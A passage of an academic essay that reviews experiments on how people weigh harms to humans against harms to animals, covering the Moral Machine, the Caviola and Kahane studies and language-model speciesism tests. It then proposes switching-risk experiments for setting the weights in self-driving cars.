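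Small samples probably also explain why, in the slow trials, the pair model ranked the goat above the boar, the boar above the deer, and the deer above the goat. No single scale can represent such a cycle, so if the cycle were real, a value-of-life scale would be unsuitable for these animals. But with six trials per pair, one or two different choices could have reversed any of the three comparisons. The direct comparisons between a man and a woman also rest on few trials. The one-value model put the man slightly higher, yet participants ran him over in four of the five slow trials that paired the two.

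Accounting for differences within categories did not improve the predictions, although Sütfeld and colleagues had expected these differences to matter. Some of the fitted values look sensible, with children above adults and the dog highest among the animals. The researchers still think a larger study would find that these differences matter.

Researchers who modelled people's choices in one experiment conclude that simple value-of-life models describe those choices well enough to be a workable basis for self-driving cars. The models' accuracy is weaker evidence for this than it seems. A ranked list, with groups first, then people, animals and objects, assigns no values, yet it would make the same predictions as the category model if the car stayed in its lane whenever both obstacles were in the same category. Someone who gives people strict priority over animals and someone who thinks a person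 counts three times as much as a dog would make the same choices in this experiment.

### What the fitted values mean

Leaving aside the lane preferences, the one-value model works like this. If obstacles A and B have values *a* and *b*, then:

chance of sparing A = 1 / (1 + e^−(*a* − *b*))

In the slow trials, the boy's value is 2.76 and the man's is 2.12. The difference is 0.64, so the model predicts that people will spare the boy 65.5% of the time.

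The predictions depend only on the differences between values. If we added 10 to every value, the predictions would stay the same, but the boy's value would fall from 1.30 times the man's to 1.05 times. The values therefore have no true zero, and we cannot infer from them that a boy counts for 30% more than a man, which is the kind of ratio the product rule needs.

The unit is also a problem because it depends on how consistently people choose. The researchers pooled everyone's answers, so a 65.5% chance of sparing the boy could mean that about two-thirds of people always spare him, or that everyone sometimes spares him and sometimes doesn't.

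Suppose every participant wants to spare a person rather than a goat but presses the wrong key 2.8% of the time, which was the error rate in slow trials with an empty lane. The formula then puts the person about 3.5 units above the goat. The gap is the same whether participants think the person's death is twice as bad as the goat's or a million times as bad. In the fast trials the error rate was 12%, which would reduce the gap to about 2 even if participants' preferences stayed the same.

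The spread of the fitted values shrank by half under time pressure. Sütfeld and colleagues say they cannot tell whether people's judgements became less clear-cut or people made more mistakes. The calculation above suggests that mistakes could explain most of the drop. Either way, the researchers see an argument for leaving such decisions to software when there is no time to think.

Running more trials would not help much in measuring the gap between people and animals. A gap of 5 means that participants spare the person 99.3% of the time, and a gap of 7 means 99.9%. Researchers would need about a thousand trials to distinguish the two, with almost no one pressing the wrong key.

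The experiment by Sütfeld and colleagues also did not test severity. Every collision was equally severe and certain to happen, so nobody had to choose between killing a dog and bruising a person. The researchers left crash severity and probability to later studies. The value estimated for the dog measures how much people wanted to avoid running it over. That could reflect its moral status, how much they thought it would lose, sympathy for an owner, or how unpleasant the collision would be to watch. A designer who multiplied this value by a severity score might count the dog's loss twice, because the value may already include it.

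### The Moral Machine

A far larger experiment has some of the same limits. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018), in *The Moral Machine experiment*, built an online game about a self-driving car whose brakes fail. Players see who will die if the car stays on course and who will die if it swerves, then click the outcome they prefer. The game collected 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. Scientific American's *Survey Polls the World* reports about 2.3 million players.

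The scenarios varied nine factors, including whether the victims were humans or pets, how many there were and how old they were. For each factor, Awad and colleagues calculated how much more often players spared one kind of victim than the other, averaging over everything else in the scene. Players spared young characters 49 percentage points more often than old ones. The three strongest preferences were for sparing humans over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. But as in the driving study, the results do not show how many pets players would trade for a person.

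Awad and colleagues point out that the result agrees with the German rule that puts human life first, but the agreement covers only deaths. The game did not ask players whether a car should kill a dog to save a passenger from a bruise, so their answers do not support the stricter reading of the rule.

The preference for humans over pets varied between countries. Awad and colleagues grouped 130 countries by their players' answers and found three clusters, which they call Western, Eastern and Southern. The preference was much weaker among players in the Southern cluster, which includes Latin America and France. Individual characteristics such as income, education and religion made little difference.

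Some players also seem to have ranked criminals below dogs. Awad and colleagues compared each character, when it appeared alone, with an adult man or woman. The cat came last, the criminal second to last and the dog just above the criminal. Players may have been judging what criminals deserve, in which case the ranking is a poor guide to how much moral status they think a criminal has. A designer who used the ranking as a set of status weights would have to build a car that protects a dog before a criminal.

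People chose to play the game, so even millions of answers may not represent a country's population. Awad and colleagues reply that the differences between countries' answers correlate with known cultural and economic differences. For example, the more a country's culture resembles that of the United States, the more its players answer like American players. This is good evidence that players weren't just clicking at random, but they could share their country's culture and still feel differently about pets from people there who didn't play.

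Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, argue, based on several studies with a revised format, that the game's trolley-style choice created the apparent wish to save some people before others, such as women before men and the rich before the poor. Players had to click on one of two outcomes, so they could not answer that the car should ignore such differences.

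That criticism concerns choices between people. Most players probably do want cars to favour people over pets. But the forced choice would also hide the views of anyone who thinks that killing five dogs is neither better nor worse than killing one person, because that player must still pick one.

### Killing a few to save many

In *Utilitarianism for animals, Kantianism for people?*, Caviola, Kahane and colleagues (2020) asked whether people are more willing to sacrifice animals than humans for the greater good. Their ten studies had 4,662 participants, most of them Americans recruited online. If Nozick's phrase "utilitarianism for animals" described most people's views, they would not object to killing one dog to save five.

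In the main study, 905 people read about a virus that would kill 100 individuals unless researchers infected and killed ten healthy ones to develop a vaccine. Each participant read about a single species and rated the killing from 1 (absolutely wrong) to 7 (absolutely right). The average rating was 2.85 for humans and 4.85 for pigs. Each effect size below is the difference between a species' average rating and the human average, divided by the typical spread of answers. Researchers usually call an effect size of 0.8 large. The last column gives the median answer among people who thought some number would be enough.

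| Species | Effect size | Killing ten is never right | Number saved that would justify killing ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | – | 65% | 100 |
| Pandas | 0.81 | 34% | 50 |
| Dogs | 0.81 | 36% | 50 |
| Squirrels | 0.94 | 39% | 50 |
| Chimpanzees | 0.96 | 30% | 45 |
| Pigs | 1.13 | 25% | 50 |

The last column gives a rough estimate of the multiplier *k*, which is how many times larger the benefit must be before a car may sacrifice a victim. It is about 10 for humans and 5 for animals. This probably understates the difference, because it leaves out the 65% who would never kill ten humans. The story also mentioned saving 100, which may have pulled answers towards that number. Nobody compared two species, so the figures can't be used to work out how many pigs count for as much as one person.

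In another study, which used the trolley problem, 400 participants rated killing one zebra to save five as more acceptable than killing one human to save five. This was true both when a bystander flipped a switch (5.03 for zebras, 4.19 for humans) and when he pushed the victim off a bridge (3.95 for zebras, 2.86 for humans). Participants also rated pushing a zebra as less acceptable than flipping the switch, although the number of deaths was the same.

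People might accept killing pigs more readily because they mind it less or because they care more about saving the larger number of pigs. To separate the two, Caviola and colleagues gave 113 people stories in which killing saved more lives than it cost, along with stories in which it cost more lives than it saved but benefited the killer. The method assumes that a person judges by the outcome with probability *U*. When she does not, she condemns the killing with probability *D*. This gives:

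- chance of condemning a killing that costs lives overall = *U* + (1 − *U*) × *D*;
- chance of condemning a killing that saves lives overall = (1 − *U*) × *D*.

Subtracting the second line from the first gives *U*, and *D* follows. Converting the average ratings into probabilities, as the researchers did, gives a *D* of about 0.85 for humans and 0.57 for pigs, and a *U* of about a quarter for humans and a third for pigs. The difference in reluctance to kill was large (effect size 1.15). The difference in concern for outcomes was smaller (0.44) and could have been due to chance. People seem to accept sacrificing pigs mainly because they mind killing them less.

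A study of 557 people covered objects as well as humans and animals. On average, participants rated killing ten humans to save 100 at 3.28, killing ten animals to save 100 at 4.70, and destroying ten chairs or paintings to save 100 at 5.83. Kahane and Caviola conclude that people apply constraints "all the way down", with weaker ones for animals and extremely weak ones for objects.

They seem right about animals, but the figure for objects is a reason for some caution about the ratings. Few people can believe that a chair has a right not to be sacrificed for other chairs. More likely, some participants avoid the top of the scale, which would also make the ratings for animals a little low. The share who say that killing is never right is better evidence. A quarter said this even about pigs, which would make no sense if they were only counting lives.

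### Strict priority in people's answers

In one study, 142 people made comparisons across species. They judged whether it was right to kill ten individuals to save 100, and whether saving any number would be enough to justify killing them.

| Sacrifice | Right to save 100 | Never right, whatever the number |
|---|---|---|
| Ten humans for pigs | 4.2% | 83.8% |
| Ten humans for humans | 51.4% | 46.5% |
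| Ten pigs for pigs | 80.3% | 18.3% |
| Ten pigs for humans | 85.9% | 14.8% |

At least 37% of participants would allow the killing of ten humans if it saved enough other humans, but not if it saved pigs, however many. If they meant this literally, no finite ratio of status weights fits their answers, though perhaps some of them just could not imagine a large enough number. This figure is more informative about belief in strict priority than the 83.8% who rejected the killing for any number of pigs, because many of those participants would refuse to kill ten humans for any reason, including saving other humans.

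Many participants also resisted adding up human lives. In the study with objects, participants rated their agreement that one chair, pig or human is less valuable than two, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7. The average was 5.36 for chairs, 4.48 for pigs and 2.35 for humans. These answers suggest that the public would find a summed score hardest to accept for human victims, although participants might dislike calling one person less valuable than two and still accept that two equal harms are twice as bad as one.

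Most of these answers concern imaginary cases, but Caviola and colleagues also measured behaviour. They told 200 people at Oxford about a plan for painful experiments on 50 infants or 50 young pigs, which would help thousands of others of the same kind. Participants could support a campaign against the plan by writing down arguments or giving up part of their £3 payment. Among those who read about infants, 38% wrote arguments and the average donation was 52p. Among those who read about pigs, 19% wrote arguments and the average donation was 21p. Both the experiments and the campaign were fictional, but participants did not know this.

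### Capacities or species

Caviola and colleagues also tested whether people protect humans less when their mental capacities are lower. They asked 233 people about killing ten victims to save 100. The victims were either fairly intelligent chimpanzees or humans whose severe cognitive impairments made them less intelligent than the chimpanzees. Participants still thought it worse to kill the humans (3.47 against 4.43, an effect size of 0.50).

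A similar study with 201 participants compared puppies that feel extreme pain with patients in a persistent vegetative state who will never feel anything again. Participants said they would find harming the puppies more unpleasant, but they considered killing the patients worse (3.10 against 3.80, an effect size of 0.38).

This result is hard to reconcile with the product rule. If severity measures lost welfare, and welfare consists of experiences, then these patients lose no welfare when they die. Their severity score is zero, so the product is zero however high their status weight. To match participants' answers, designers would need a wider idea of harm or a separate rule against killing people. Some participants may not have fully accepted the story, since the average rating of the patients' suffering was 3.3 on a scale where 1 meant none. They may also have been thinking of the patients'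 families.

Mental capacities do have some influence. In a study of 625 people, participants were slightly more willing to sacrifice members of an imaginary alien species that could not plan or use language. Whether the aliens could feel pain made no difference. This is surprising because in several of the other studies, people who thought an animal could suffer more were also more reluctant to harm it. Caviola and colleagues suggest that their description of the aliens' feelings may have been inadequate, or that people find aliens hard to imagine.

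Social closeness does not seem to explain the results either. The 301 participants made similar judgments whether the dog sacrificed to save five was one of their own or unfamiliar, and whether the person sacrificed was a brother or a stranger.

Kahane and Caviola think a simple preference for our own species explains much of what remains. They also report that, among 257 people, those with more speciesist views tended to have more racist and sexist ones, with moderate correlations of 0.32 and 0.41. Many people who put humans first are neither racist nor sexist. Kahane and Caviola do not think the evidence is strong enough to dismiss the common view that people count for more, but they think the difference in status between people and animals would be considerably smaller without these biases.

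### Children and adults

In *Children Prioritize Humans Over Animals Less Than Adults Do* (2021), Wilks, Caviola, Kahane and Bloom asked participants which of two sinking boats to rescue, to find out how many animals people would trade for a human. The passengers could not swim, and only one boat could be rescued. One boat might hold a human and the other 1, 2, 10 or 100 dogs or pigs. Participants could also say that they could not decide.

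According to Kahane and Caviola, 61% of the 224 adults chose to save one human over 100 dogs, and more than 77% chose to save one human over 100 pigs. Among the 249 primary-school children, by contrast, 71% chose to save 100 dogs over one human, and 35% chose to save one dog over one human. For pigs, the figures were 53% and 18%.

The boat task comes closer to measuring a ratio than most of these experiments do. If 100 dogs' deaths are 100 times as bad as one, the typical adult thinks a human death is more than 100 times as bad as a dog's. In the earlier case of the dog and the woman, the break-even ratio was 67 when every death scored 1, so this adult should want the car to brake. A child who would save one dog over one human should want it to swerve towards the woman. But the task never offered more than 100 dogs, so it sets no upper limit on the adults' ratio and cannot distinguish a very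 high ratio from strict priority for humans.

Other questions produce a much smaller gap. In the study with objects, participants placed animals on a line from −50 for objects to +50 for humans, and the average answer was about +24. If objects count as 0 and humans as 1, that is a weight of 0.74, so two animals' deaths would be worse than one human's. Kahane and Caviola also describe a study in which 140 people divided $100 between two charities presented as equally effective at reducing suffering. On average, they gave $68 to the human charity and $32 to the animal charity, a ratio of about two to one. Different people answered these questions, and the charities dealt with suffering rather than death. Even so, it would be hard to find one status weight that fits both a ratio of two and a ratio above 100.

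The difference between children and adults also seems to exist outside the United States. *Reasoning to Justify Eating Animals Varies With Age* (2025) reports that researchers have replicated it in Poland. The paper also describes a British study in which children aged 9 to 11 scored lower than adults on a measure of speciesism and were more likely to think of farmed animals as pets.

Children in the boat study rated the minds and feelings of humans and animals much as adults did, so a belief that dogs are as clever as people does not explain why they saved dogs. Kahane and Caviola suggest that children become more speciesist as they grow up partly to justify eating meat. Alternatively, young children may not yet understand how much a person loses by dying, such as decades of plans and relationships. If so, children and adults might disagree more about severity than about moral status. The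 boat task cannot separate these explanations, because every passenger left behind drowns.

### Language models

A machine's designers might use a language model to judge cases they had not foreseen. In *Speciesism in AI*, Jotautaitė, Caviola and colleagues (2025) tested seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, on the boat dilemmas, asking each question 50 times. The models chose one human over several animals more often than people did, but agreed slightly less than people with openly speciesist statements.

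The models also seemed to respond to mental capacities. They showed no preference for humans when the human and the animal had equal capacities, and they tended to save the animal when it was more capable. Jotautaitė and colleagues tentatively suggest that the models may give more weight to cognitive capacity than to species. That would be the opposite of what Caviola and colleagues found when they asked people about chimpanzees and humans with severe impairments. A car that relied on such a model might give less protection to a person with a cognitive disability.

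In a separate test, 17 models judged 1,003 statements that took some use of animals for granted, such as praise for a pigskin jacket. On average, the models classified 86% of the statements as speciesist but only 34% as morally wrong. They called 69% of the statements about rabbits wrong, compared with 27% of those about sheep. The share also varied with the animals' use, from 28% for meat to 49% for fur, so some of the difference between species may come from how people use each animal. The test left out dogs and cats, the animals a city car is most likely to hit, so it does not show how the models would judge harm to them.

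More capable models were not consistently more critical. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rated 30% of the statements as wrong, while the later Claude 3.7 Sonnet rated 19% as wrong and Claude Sonnet 4 rated 21%. The leading models of 2026 may answer differently, and a company could unintentionally change how its cars treat animals by updating their language model.

Jotautaitė and colleagues assume that the models' training data included the psychological questionnaires, so a model may have learned which answers look good. They also repeated each question until the model gave a valid answer. The boat results therefore show what a model chooses from a fixed list, and a model that controlled a vehicle might act differently.

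## What experiments would have to show before a machine used the scale

Self-driving cars on the road already treat some animals differently from others. Berk (2024), in *How Will Self-Driving Cars Learn to Make Life-and-Death Choices?*, gives two examples from David Margines, a product director at Waymo. For large animals, the company gives priority to preventing injuries to people. For chipmunks and birds, its software accounts for the possible danger of braking or swerving. Savulescu, Gyngell and Kahane (2021), in *Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP) and controversial novel technologies*, think a self-driving car needs "a sort of 'moral status detector'" to respond differently to a backpack, an empty car, a dog and a person.

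A car that recognises a dog still needs to know how much risk to a person the dog's life is worth. The argument for turning to experiments goes roughly like this:

1. A car that trades risks to people against risks to animals uses some weights, even if nobody wrote them down.
2. Moral theory does not tell designers what the weights should be.
3. Different weights lead to different decisions.
4. Every car in a fleet runs the same software, so the fleet repeats any mistake in the weights.
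5. So designers should have experimental support for the weights before they use them.

The first premise is true of any car that does not follow strict priority, although the weights may vary between situations if nobody has checked them.

Savulescu and his co-authors support the second premise by pointing out how much moral theories conflict. In the classic trolley case, utilitarians would divert the trolley from five people towards one, but some deontologists think that would be wrong. Strict egalitarians should presumably toss a coin to give all six people an equal chance of survival. A follower of Singer could object that equal consideration fixes the status weights at one to one, but that would still leave the severities undetermined. A dog's death scored about 0.08 of a human death on one estimate of welfare ranges and 0.006 on another, and the two figures led to opposite decisions.

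The third premise is true of only some decisions. When the woman at the kerb faced a 5% risk of injury, the break-even ratio was 67 for the assumed injury and 6,667 for a minor one. Designers could run their software in simulation with ratios from 10 to 10,000 to see which decisions change. If the ratio rarely affects what the car does, there is little point in an expensive study of it.

To see why the fourth premise matters, suppose a fleet faces the choice between the dog and the woman a thousand times, and the company has counted a person 50 times as much as a dog when the right figure is 100. Every car then swerves, and the fleet injures about 50 people to save a thousand dogs. Human drivers also make mistakes, but they don't all make the same one. But a company can correct its whole fleet with one update, so this premise supports monitoring the cars after release as well as testing the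 weights beforehand.

Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion also requires that experiments can provide what theory leaves out, and perhaps nothing can. Whether an experiment helps depends on what it measures.

### Four things evidence could support

Experiments could support injury predictions, estimates of animal welfare, claims about how consistent people's judgements are, and claims about what the public will accept. People can easily mistake success with one of these for success with another.

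Injury predictions are the easiest to test. If the software gives a kind of swerve a 5% risk of injuring someone, about 25 of every 500 such swerves should injure someone. A 2% risk would lead to about 10, so records of that size could usually tell the two apart. Running those swerves as an experiment would be unethical, so researchers would have to use dummies, simulations and reconstructed crashes, and then compare the predictions with real collisions. They would need veterinary records to do the same for dogs.

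Evidence about animal welfare is harder to interpret. Researchers could measure how much food a dog with a sore leg gives up to get a painkiller, and whether a dog with a different injury gives up more. This might show which injury is worse for dogs. Comparing either injury with a person's would still require an assumption about how intense a dog's pain can be relative to ours.

People's judgements are consistent if each person's answers don't contradict each other and stay much the same a month later. The answers also shouldn't depend on things that don't matter morally, such as whether participants read about a crash or watch it. Consistent judgements can still be wrong, as when someone always values foreigners half as much as compatriots.

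Public acceptance is a separate question, because people may approve of a rule but refuse to buy a car that follows it. *The Moral Psychology of AI and the Ethical Opt-Out Problem* argues that even the best moral program would do no good if it clashed with users' preferences and they chose not to use the machine. Savulescu and his co-authors describe an earlier survey in which 76% of participants said they would prefer cars to save the most lives in a crash. Yet when participants rated how willing they would be to buy a car, on a scale up to 100, they gave 50 to one that protected them and their families and 19 to one that would sacrifice them.

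Sales figures would also leave out many of the people at risk. A customer who dislikes a robotaxi's rules can take the bus, but pedestrians still have to share the street with it.

None of this evidence would settle whether moral status has degrees. Suppose the injury predictions are accurate, a dog's fracture hurts exactly as much as a person's, everyone consistently says that the person's fracture is 50 times as bad, and customers are happy with cars that use this figure. Singer could accept all these findings and still hold that the two fractures are equally bad, while Kagan could accept them and think that 50 is far too high.

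### Finding the risk at which people switch

Researchers can test whether the product rule describes how people judge harms. The argument for multiplying assumes that trade-offs between harms are the same for every kind of victim, and experiments can check whether people's answers fit that assumption.

The test needs to vary the kind of victim, the severity of the harm and its probability independently. Suppose braking is certain to break a dog's leg, and swerving spares the dog but puts a pedestrian at some risk of death. Researchers start with a tiny risk to the pedestrian and raise it until the participant switches from swerving to braking. If she switches at 2%, she thinks the dog's broken leg is as bad as a 2% risk of a person's death.

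With a person's death as 1 and a person's status weight as 1, the product rule predicts:

switching risk = probability of the harm × status weight × severity

Participants also answer the same questions about a cyclist in the dog's place. Those answers show how severe participants think each injury is for a person, and the rival rules then make different predictions about the dog. In this example, the product rule uses a weight of 0.2 for dogs, while the additive rule subtracts a fixed 0.08 from the score whenever the victim is a dog.

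| Certain harm | Switching risk, cyclist | Dog, product rule | Dog, additive rule | Dog, strict priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broken leg | 10% | 2% | 2% | No switch |
| Crushed pelvis | 30% | 6% | 22% | No switch |
| Death | 100% | 20% | 92% | No switch |

The gap between the cyclist and the dog grows in proportion to severity under the product rule, from 8 percentage points to 24 and then 80, but stays at 8 points under the additive rule. Someone who gives people strict priority never switches, because she would brake at any risk to the pedestrian. A study of broken legs alone could not distinguish the product rule from the additive one, since both predict 2%.

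The test would also detect views like those of Ana, the designer who thought a person's broken leg was twice as bad as a dog's but a person's death was twenty times as bad. The gap she sees between person and dog grows with severity, but faster than it would under the product rule.

Varying the probability of harm tests another part of the rule, that harms are weighted by their probability. If the dog has a 50% chance of a broken leg instead of a certain one, the switching risk should fall from 2% to 1%. A participant who still says 2% isn't following this part of the rule. Without this check, researchers might mistake how she thinks about risk for her view of dogs.

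Strict priority for people over animals is hard to identify because no experiment can offer every possible risk. Someone who refuses to swerve to save a dog at a one-in-a-thousand risk of killing a pedestrian might do so at one in a million. People also often treat very small risks as zero, so a believer in strict priority might swerve at one in ten million only because she thinks the pedestrian will be unharmed. Describing the risk across a fleet, as one death in ten million such swerves, may help.

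Researchers also have to decide how to treat differences in what the victims lose. In absolute terms, a dog's fracture may be half as bad as a person's, while its death is a twelfth as bad. Someone who believes this and gives both victims the same status weight would fail the test in the table, even though she multiplies severity by status. To test the product rule with absolute severity, researchers would need separate figures for how bad each harm is for a dog, and would need to fix them before looking at the answers, because figures adjusted afterwards could be made to fit any set of answers.

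Asking people to rate each harm from 1 to 10 would be simpler, but the ratings can't reliably show whether people multiply severity by moral status or add the two. Suppose someone thinks a mild harm to a dog has a badness of 10 and a severe one 100, and that the same harms to a person have a badness of 100 and 1,000. If her ratings follow the number of zeros, she rates the dog's harms 1 and 2 and the person's harms 2 and 3. The person's harms are now rated 1 point higher at both severities, as if she were adding. Switching risks avoid this problem because probabilities have a true zero, so a 20% risk is twice a 10% risk.

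### When an average misleads

Even with switching risks, the average answer can fit the product rule perfectly when no participant's own answers do. Suppose two participants, Carla and Dev, both give the answers shown for the cyclist in the table above. Carla cares mostly about dogs' pain, and Dev cares mostly about their deaths.

| Certain harm | Cyclist, both | Dog, Carla | Dog, Dev | Dog, average |
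|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broken leg | 10% | 5% | 1% | 3% |
| Crushed pelvis | 30% | 8% | 10% | 9% |
| Death | 100% | 10% | 50% | 30% |

The average for the dog is exactly 0.3 times the figure for the cyclist in every row, as it would be if people multiplied severity by a status weight of 0.3. But no single weight fits Carla, who thinks a dog's death is only twice as bad as its broken leg, or Dev, who thinks it is 50 times as bad.

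A more likely example is a public divided between two simple views. If 30% of people treat dogs and people alike and 70% give people strict priority, the average weight is again 0.3 for every harm. A car using that weight would follow a rule that nobody in the survey believes in. This is a serious possibility because at least 37% of participants in one earlier study gave answers that fit strict priority for humans over pigs.

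To avoid this, researchers have to ask each participant about every combination and fit the rules to each person's answers separately. Three kinds of victim, three severities and two probabilities make 18 combinations. If each question halves the range of possible risks, seven questions are enough to find the risk at which a participant switches choices to within one percentage point, so the whole test takes 126 questions. Risks well below 1% would need more questions. Participants could answer over two sessions and repeat some questions a month later.

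In a test this long, some people will notice the pattern by the fiftieth question and start doing arithmetic, which would make them look more like multipliers than they are. A second group, in which each person answers about only one combination, would help detect this. If the two groups' averages differ a lot, the long test has probably changed how people answer.

The product rule should also predict answers that researchers did not use to fit it. If a participant's answers about broken legs and deaths imply a weight of 0.2, that weight should predict her answers about a crushed pelvis. A car will encounter situations that the researchers' questions did not cover, so a rule that works only on the questions used to fit it would be of little use.

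### What the nearest experiments tested

Among traffic studies, those based on the agent-deed-consequences model come closest to this kind of study. They vary several features of a story independently, as the test above requires, but those features are the driver's character, whether the driver obeys the rules, and the outcome.

*Deciphering moral intuition* (Dubljević, Sattler and Racine, 2018) reported the first direct tests of the model, using stories about a medical diagnosis and a hijacked plane. These two stories remained from seven drafts after experts found one implausible, people in trial interviews found two unclear, and two more failed a check on whether readers noticed the intended differences. A study of dogs and pedestrians would need similar checks. For example, readers who assume that a dog with a broken leg will be put down are judging a death rather than an injury. The researchers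 also found that the effects of the three components varied in strength when the stakes were high, so results from minor incidents may not carry over to serious crashes.

*Morality on the road* (2025) surveyed 274 people with at least a master's degree in philosophy. Each read one story about a parent driving a child to school and one about a man taking his mother's cat to an animal hospital, and rated what the driver did from 1 to 10. Obeying traffic rules raised the average rating by 2.73 points, and a good outcome raised it by 1.08. The philosophers' preferred moral theories made no detectable difference to the ratings.

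The averages for character and rules happen to look multiplicative:

| Driver's character | Broke the rule | Obeyed the rule | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | 2.87 | 4.67 | 1.63 |
| Good | 4.59 | 7.77 | 1.69 |

Obeying the rule raised the rating by 1.8 points for a bad driver and 3.2 for a good one, but by nearly the same ratio for both. This doesn't show that the philosophers were multiplying, because a rating from 1 to 10 has no true zero. Each philosopher also rated only one version of each story, so nobody can tell whether any individual's judgements had this pattern.

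The story about the cat explained only about 8% of the variation in ratings, compared with about 49% for the school run, and the researchers left it out of their later tests. Even a successful version would have revealed little about harm to animals, because the driver's attitude to a stray dog was there to show his character. The researchers also acknowledge that they described human drivers and actual outcomes, not automated cars and risks. People may judge an unlucky driver more harshly than a lucky one who took the same risk, but a car has to choose before anyone knows the outcome.

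Cecchini and colleagues followed this with the 2026 driving-simulation study. They surveyed professional ethicists and showed clips to 146 students in a room with a 360-degree screen. The students judged the drives but did not drive themselves. Each watched 15 clips from five stories, including one in which a cow crosses the road while a man drives his pregnant wife to hospital. Good character raised the students' personal ratings by 3.27 points, obeying the rules by 0.88 and a good outcome by 0.73.

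Showing every student many versions is an improvement because it lets researchers compare one person's ratings across versions. However, the main statistical model allowed students to differ only in how high their ratings were overall. It assumed that character, rules and outcomes affected everyone equally, so it could not distinguish people like Carla from people like Dev. The researchers also did not vary the kind of victim, the severity of the injury or its probability. They had earlier found that ethicists favoured rule-breakers in text and rule-followers on video, which is a good reason to run the product-rule test in both formats.

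Gros, Werkhoven and colleagues (2025), in *A methodology for ethical decision-making in automated vehicles*, asked which considerations matter at all. They gave 100 people, mostly students, an initial set of 11 attributes, such as physical harm and legality, though their results report scores for ten. Participants rated how relevant each was, from 1 to 5, in critical situations, where death was likely, and in ordinary driving. Four attributes changed significantly:

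| Attribute | Critical | Ordinary |
|---|---|---|
| Physical harm | 4.61 | 3.91 |
| Psychological harm | 3.69 | 2.81 |
| Legality of the car's action | 2.42 | 3.07 |
| Avoiding damage to the car | 2.01 | 3.80 |

Gros and colleagues suggest that the weights in a car's software may need to change with the situation. If they are right, a product rule with fixed weights would be inadequate. But fixed weights could produce the same pattern of ratings, because the risk to people is small in ordinary driving and the cost of repairs matters more by comparison. By the Department of Transportation's figures, $20,000 of damage is worse than a 1 in 1,000 risk of death but much less bad than a 1 in 10 risk, even though both comparisons use the same value of a life. We can't tell from the ratings which explanation is right, because they measure how relevant something seems, not how much of it people would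 trade for something else.

The study also left animals out of its ratings. About half the participants thought the list was incomplete, and they most often suggested considering the surroundings. The researchers therefore added an environmental harm category covering damage to nature, animals and property, but nobody scored it. A follow-up would need to divide that category, because a designer who gave it a single weight would treat harm to a dog and damage to a garden wall as the same kind of loss.

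### Prejudice against animals

Singer has a strong objection to taking weights from the public. *Peter Singer's first published piece on AI* quotes an article in which he and a co-author criticise a proposal to build ethics into AI on the assumption that most people normally behave ethically. They reply that most people buy factory-farmed products. A reader's comment under Fai's post *AI ethics* quotes their similar warning about Delphi, a language model trained on people's moral judgements. They say nobody should use Delphi's output as a model for building ethics into AI until Delphi is less speciesist.

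If most people are prejudiced against animals, a larger survey will only measure the prejudice more precisely. Finding that people follow the product rule would not rule out prejudice either, because someone who counts every harm to a dog at a hundredth of its true importance still multiplies and would pass the test perfectly.

Savulescu and colleagues have the best reply. They agree that prejudice can discredit an intuition, and that a preference for saving one's own ethnic group should have no influence, however common it is. But they argue that we need intuitions, because moral theories rely on them too. If we ignore the public's intuitions, we are left with those of a few philosophers, who may have unusual backgrounds and whose judgements also change with the wording of a question. Public judgements can therefore count as evidence unless we find a reason to distrust them.

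Savulescu and colleagues think an intuition gains support when people in many cultures share it. That is reasonable as a general policy, but there may be a reason to distrust shared intuitions about animals. People everywhere benefit from ranking humans first, and animals can't take part in the surveys. Agreement across cultures is therefore weaker evidence about animals than about, say, whether to keep promises.

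Experiments can help find prejudice in how people weigh harms to animals. Researchers could check whether people give pigs more weight after learning how pigs behave, or whether people who think dogs and pigs suffer equally still give dogs more weight. A designer could then discount judgements that depend on which animals people eat.

According to Berk, Singer worries that people who program cars will favour humans and companion animals, but he would prefer that compromise to no concern for animals. He also wants expert advice and regulation, rather than leaving the matter to the market.

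### Opinion and justification

The philosopher John Harris objects to getting moral rules from surveys. He replied to the Moral Machine experiment in *The Immoral Machine* (2020) and discussed that reply in a talk, *The moral status of so-called moral machines*. He compares the experiment to deciding whether the world is flat by asking people which shape they would prefer.

Harris's argument depends on a distinction between a preference and a moral judgement. Someone can prefer that a car hit the dog without having any moral reason, just as they can pick a side by tossing a coin. He thinks that to solve a moral dilemma, a person has to weigh the considerations that create it and find reasons that justify one answer. Forty million clicks and a switching risk of 2% don't provide those reasons.

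Harris is right that no survey result justifies a weight by itself. The comparison with the flat earth is less convincing, because we can check the earth's shape without consulting anyone's opinion. We have no such way to check a status weight, and philosophers themselves often reject a theory because it gives the wrong answer about a case.

Savulescu and his co-authors propose a method called collective reflective equilibrium in practice, which uses surveys without treating them as votes. They base it on John Rawls's idea of adjusting principles and judgements until they fit together. People deliberate using both survey results and moral theories, and either can lead them to revise the other. Public attitudes have more influence where reasonable people disagree than where there is an ethical consensus. Savulescu and his co-authors add that public support gives some reason to adopt a policy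 in a democracy, though other reasons can outweigh it.

The test might show that people think death is much worse than injury for humans but only slightly worse for dogs. A panel could then ask them why. If they say that dogs have no plans for the future, the panel can check whether that is true and whether it justifies such a large difference. If they simply hadn't thought about what a dog loses, their answers should count for less. Gros and her colleagues asked participants to explain their ratings, and a test of the product rule should do the same. Asking for explanations answers the objection that surveys collect only bare preferences, though it wouldn't satisfy someone who thinks reasons alone should decide.

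### Human rights

Another objection is that some majority preferences conflict with human rights. Article 2 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects everyone's right to life, and Article 14 prohibits discrimination in the enjoyment of the Convention's rights. Suppose surveys found that people in one country preferred to spare the young and people in another preferred to spare the old. If a manufacturer programmed its cars to follow these preferences, it would give old people less protection in the first country and children less in the second. Even a large majority would not justify this, because one purpose of such rights is to protect people from majorities.

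A survey might not help the manufacturer in a negligence case either. English courts ask what a reasonable person would have done. In *Healthcare at Home v Common Services Agency*, the UK Supreme Court said that evidence of how actual people would have acted is irrelevant, because the court itself has to apply the standard.

The best reply is to let rights limit what the survey can decide. Designers would give every person the same status weight, whatever the public says about age, wealth or criminal records. They would use public judgements only for questions that this leaves open, such as how much weight to give a dog, because the Convention's right to life covers only people.

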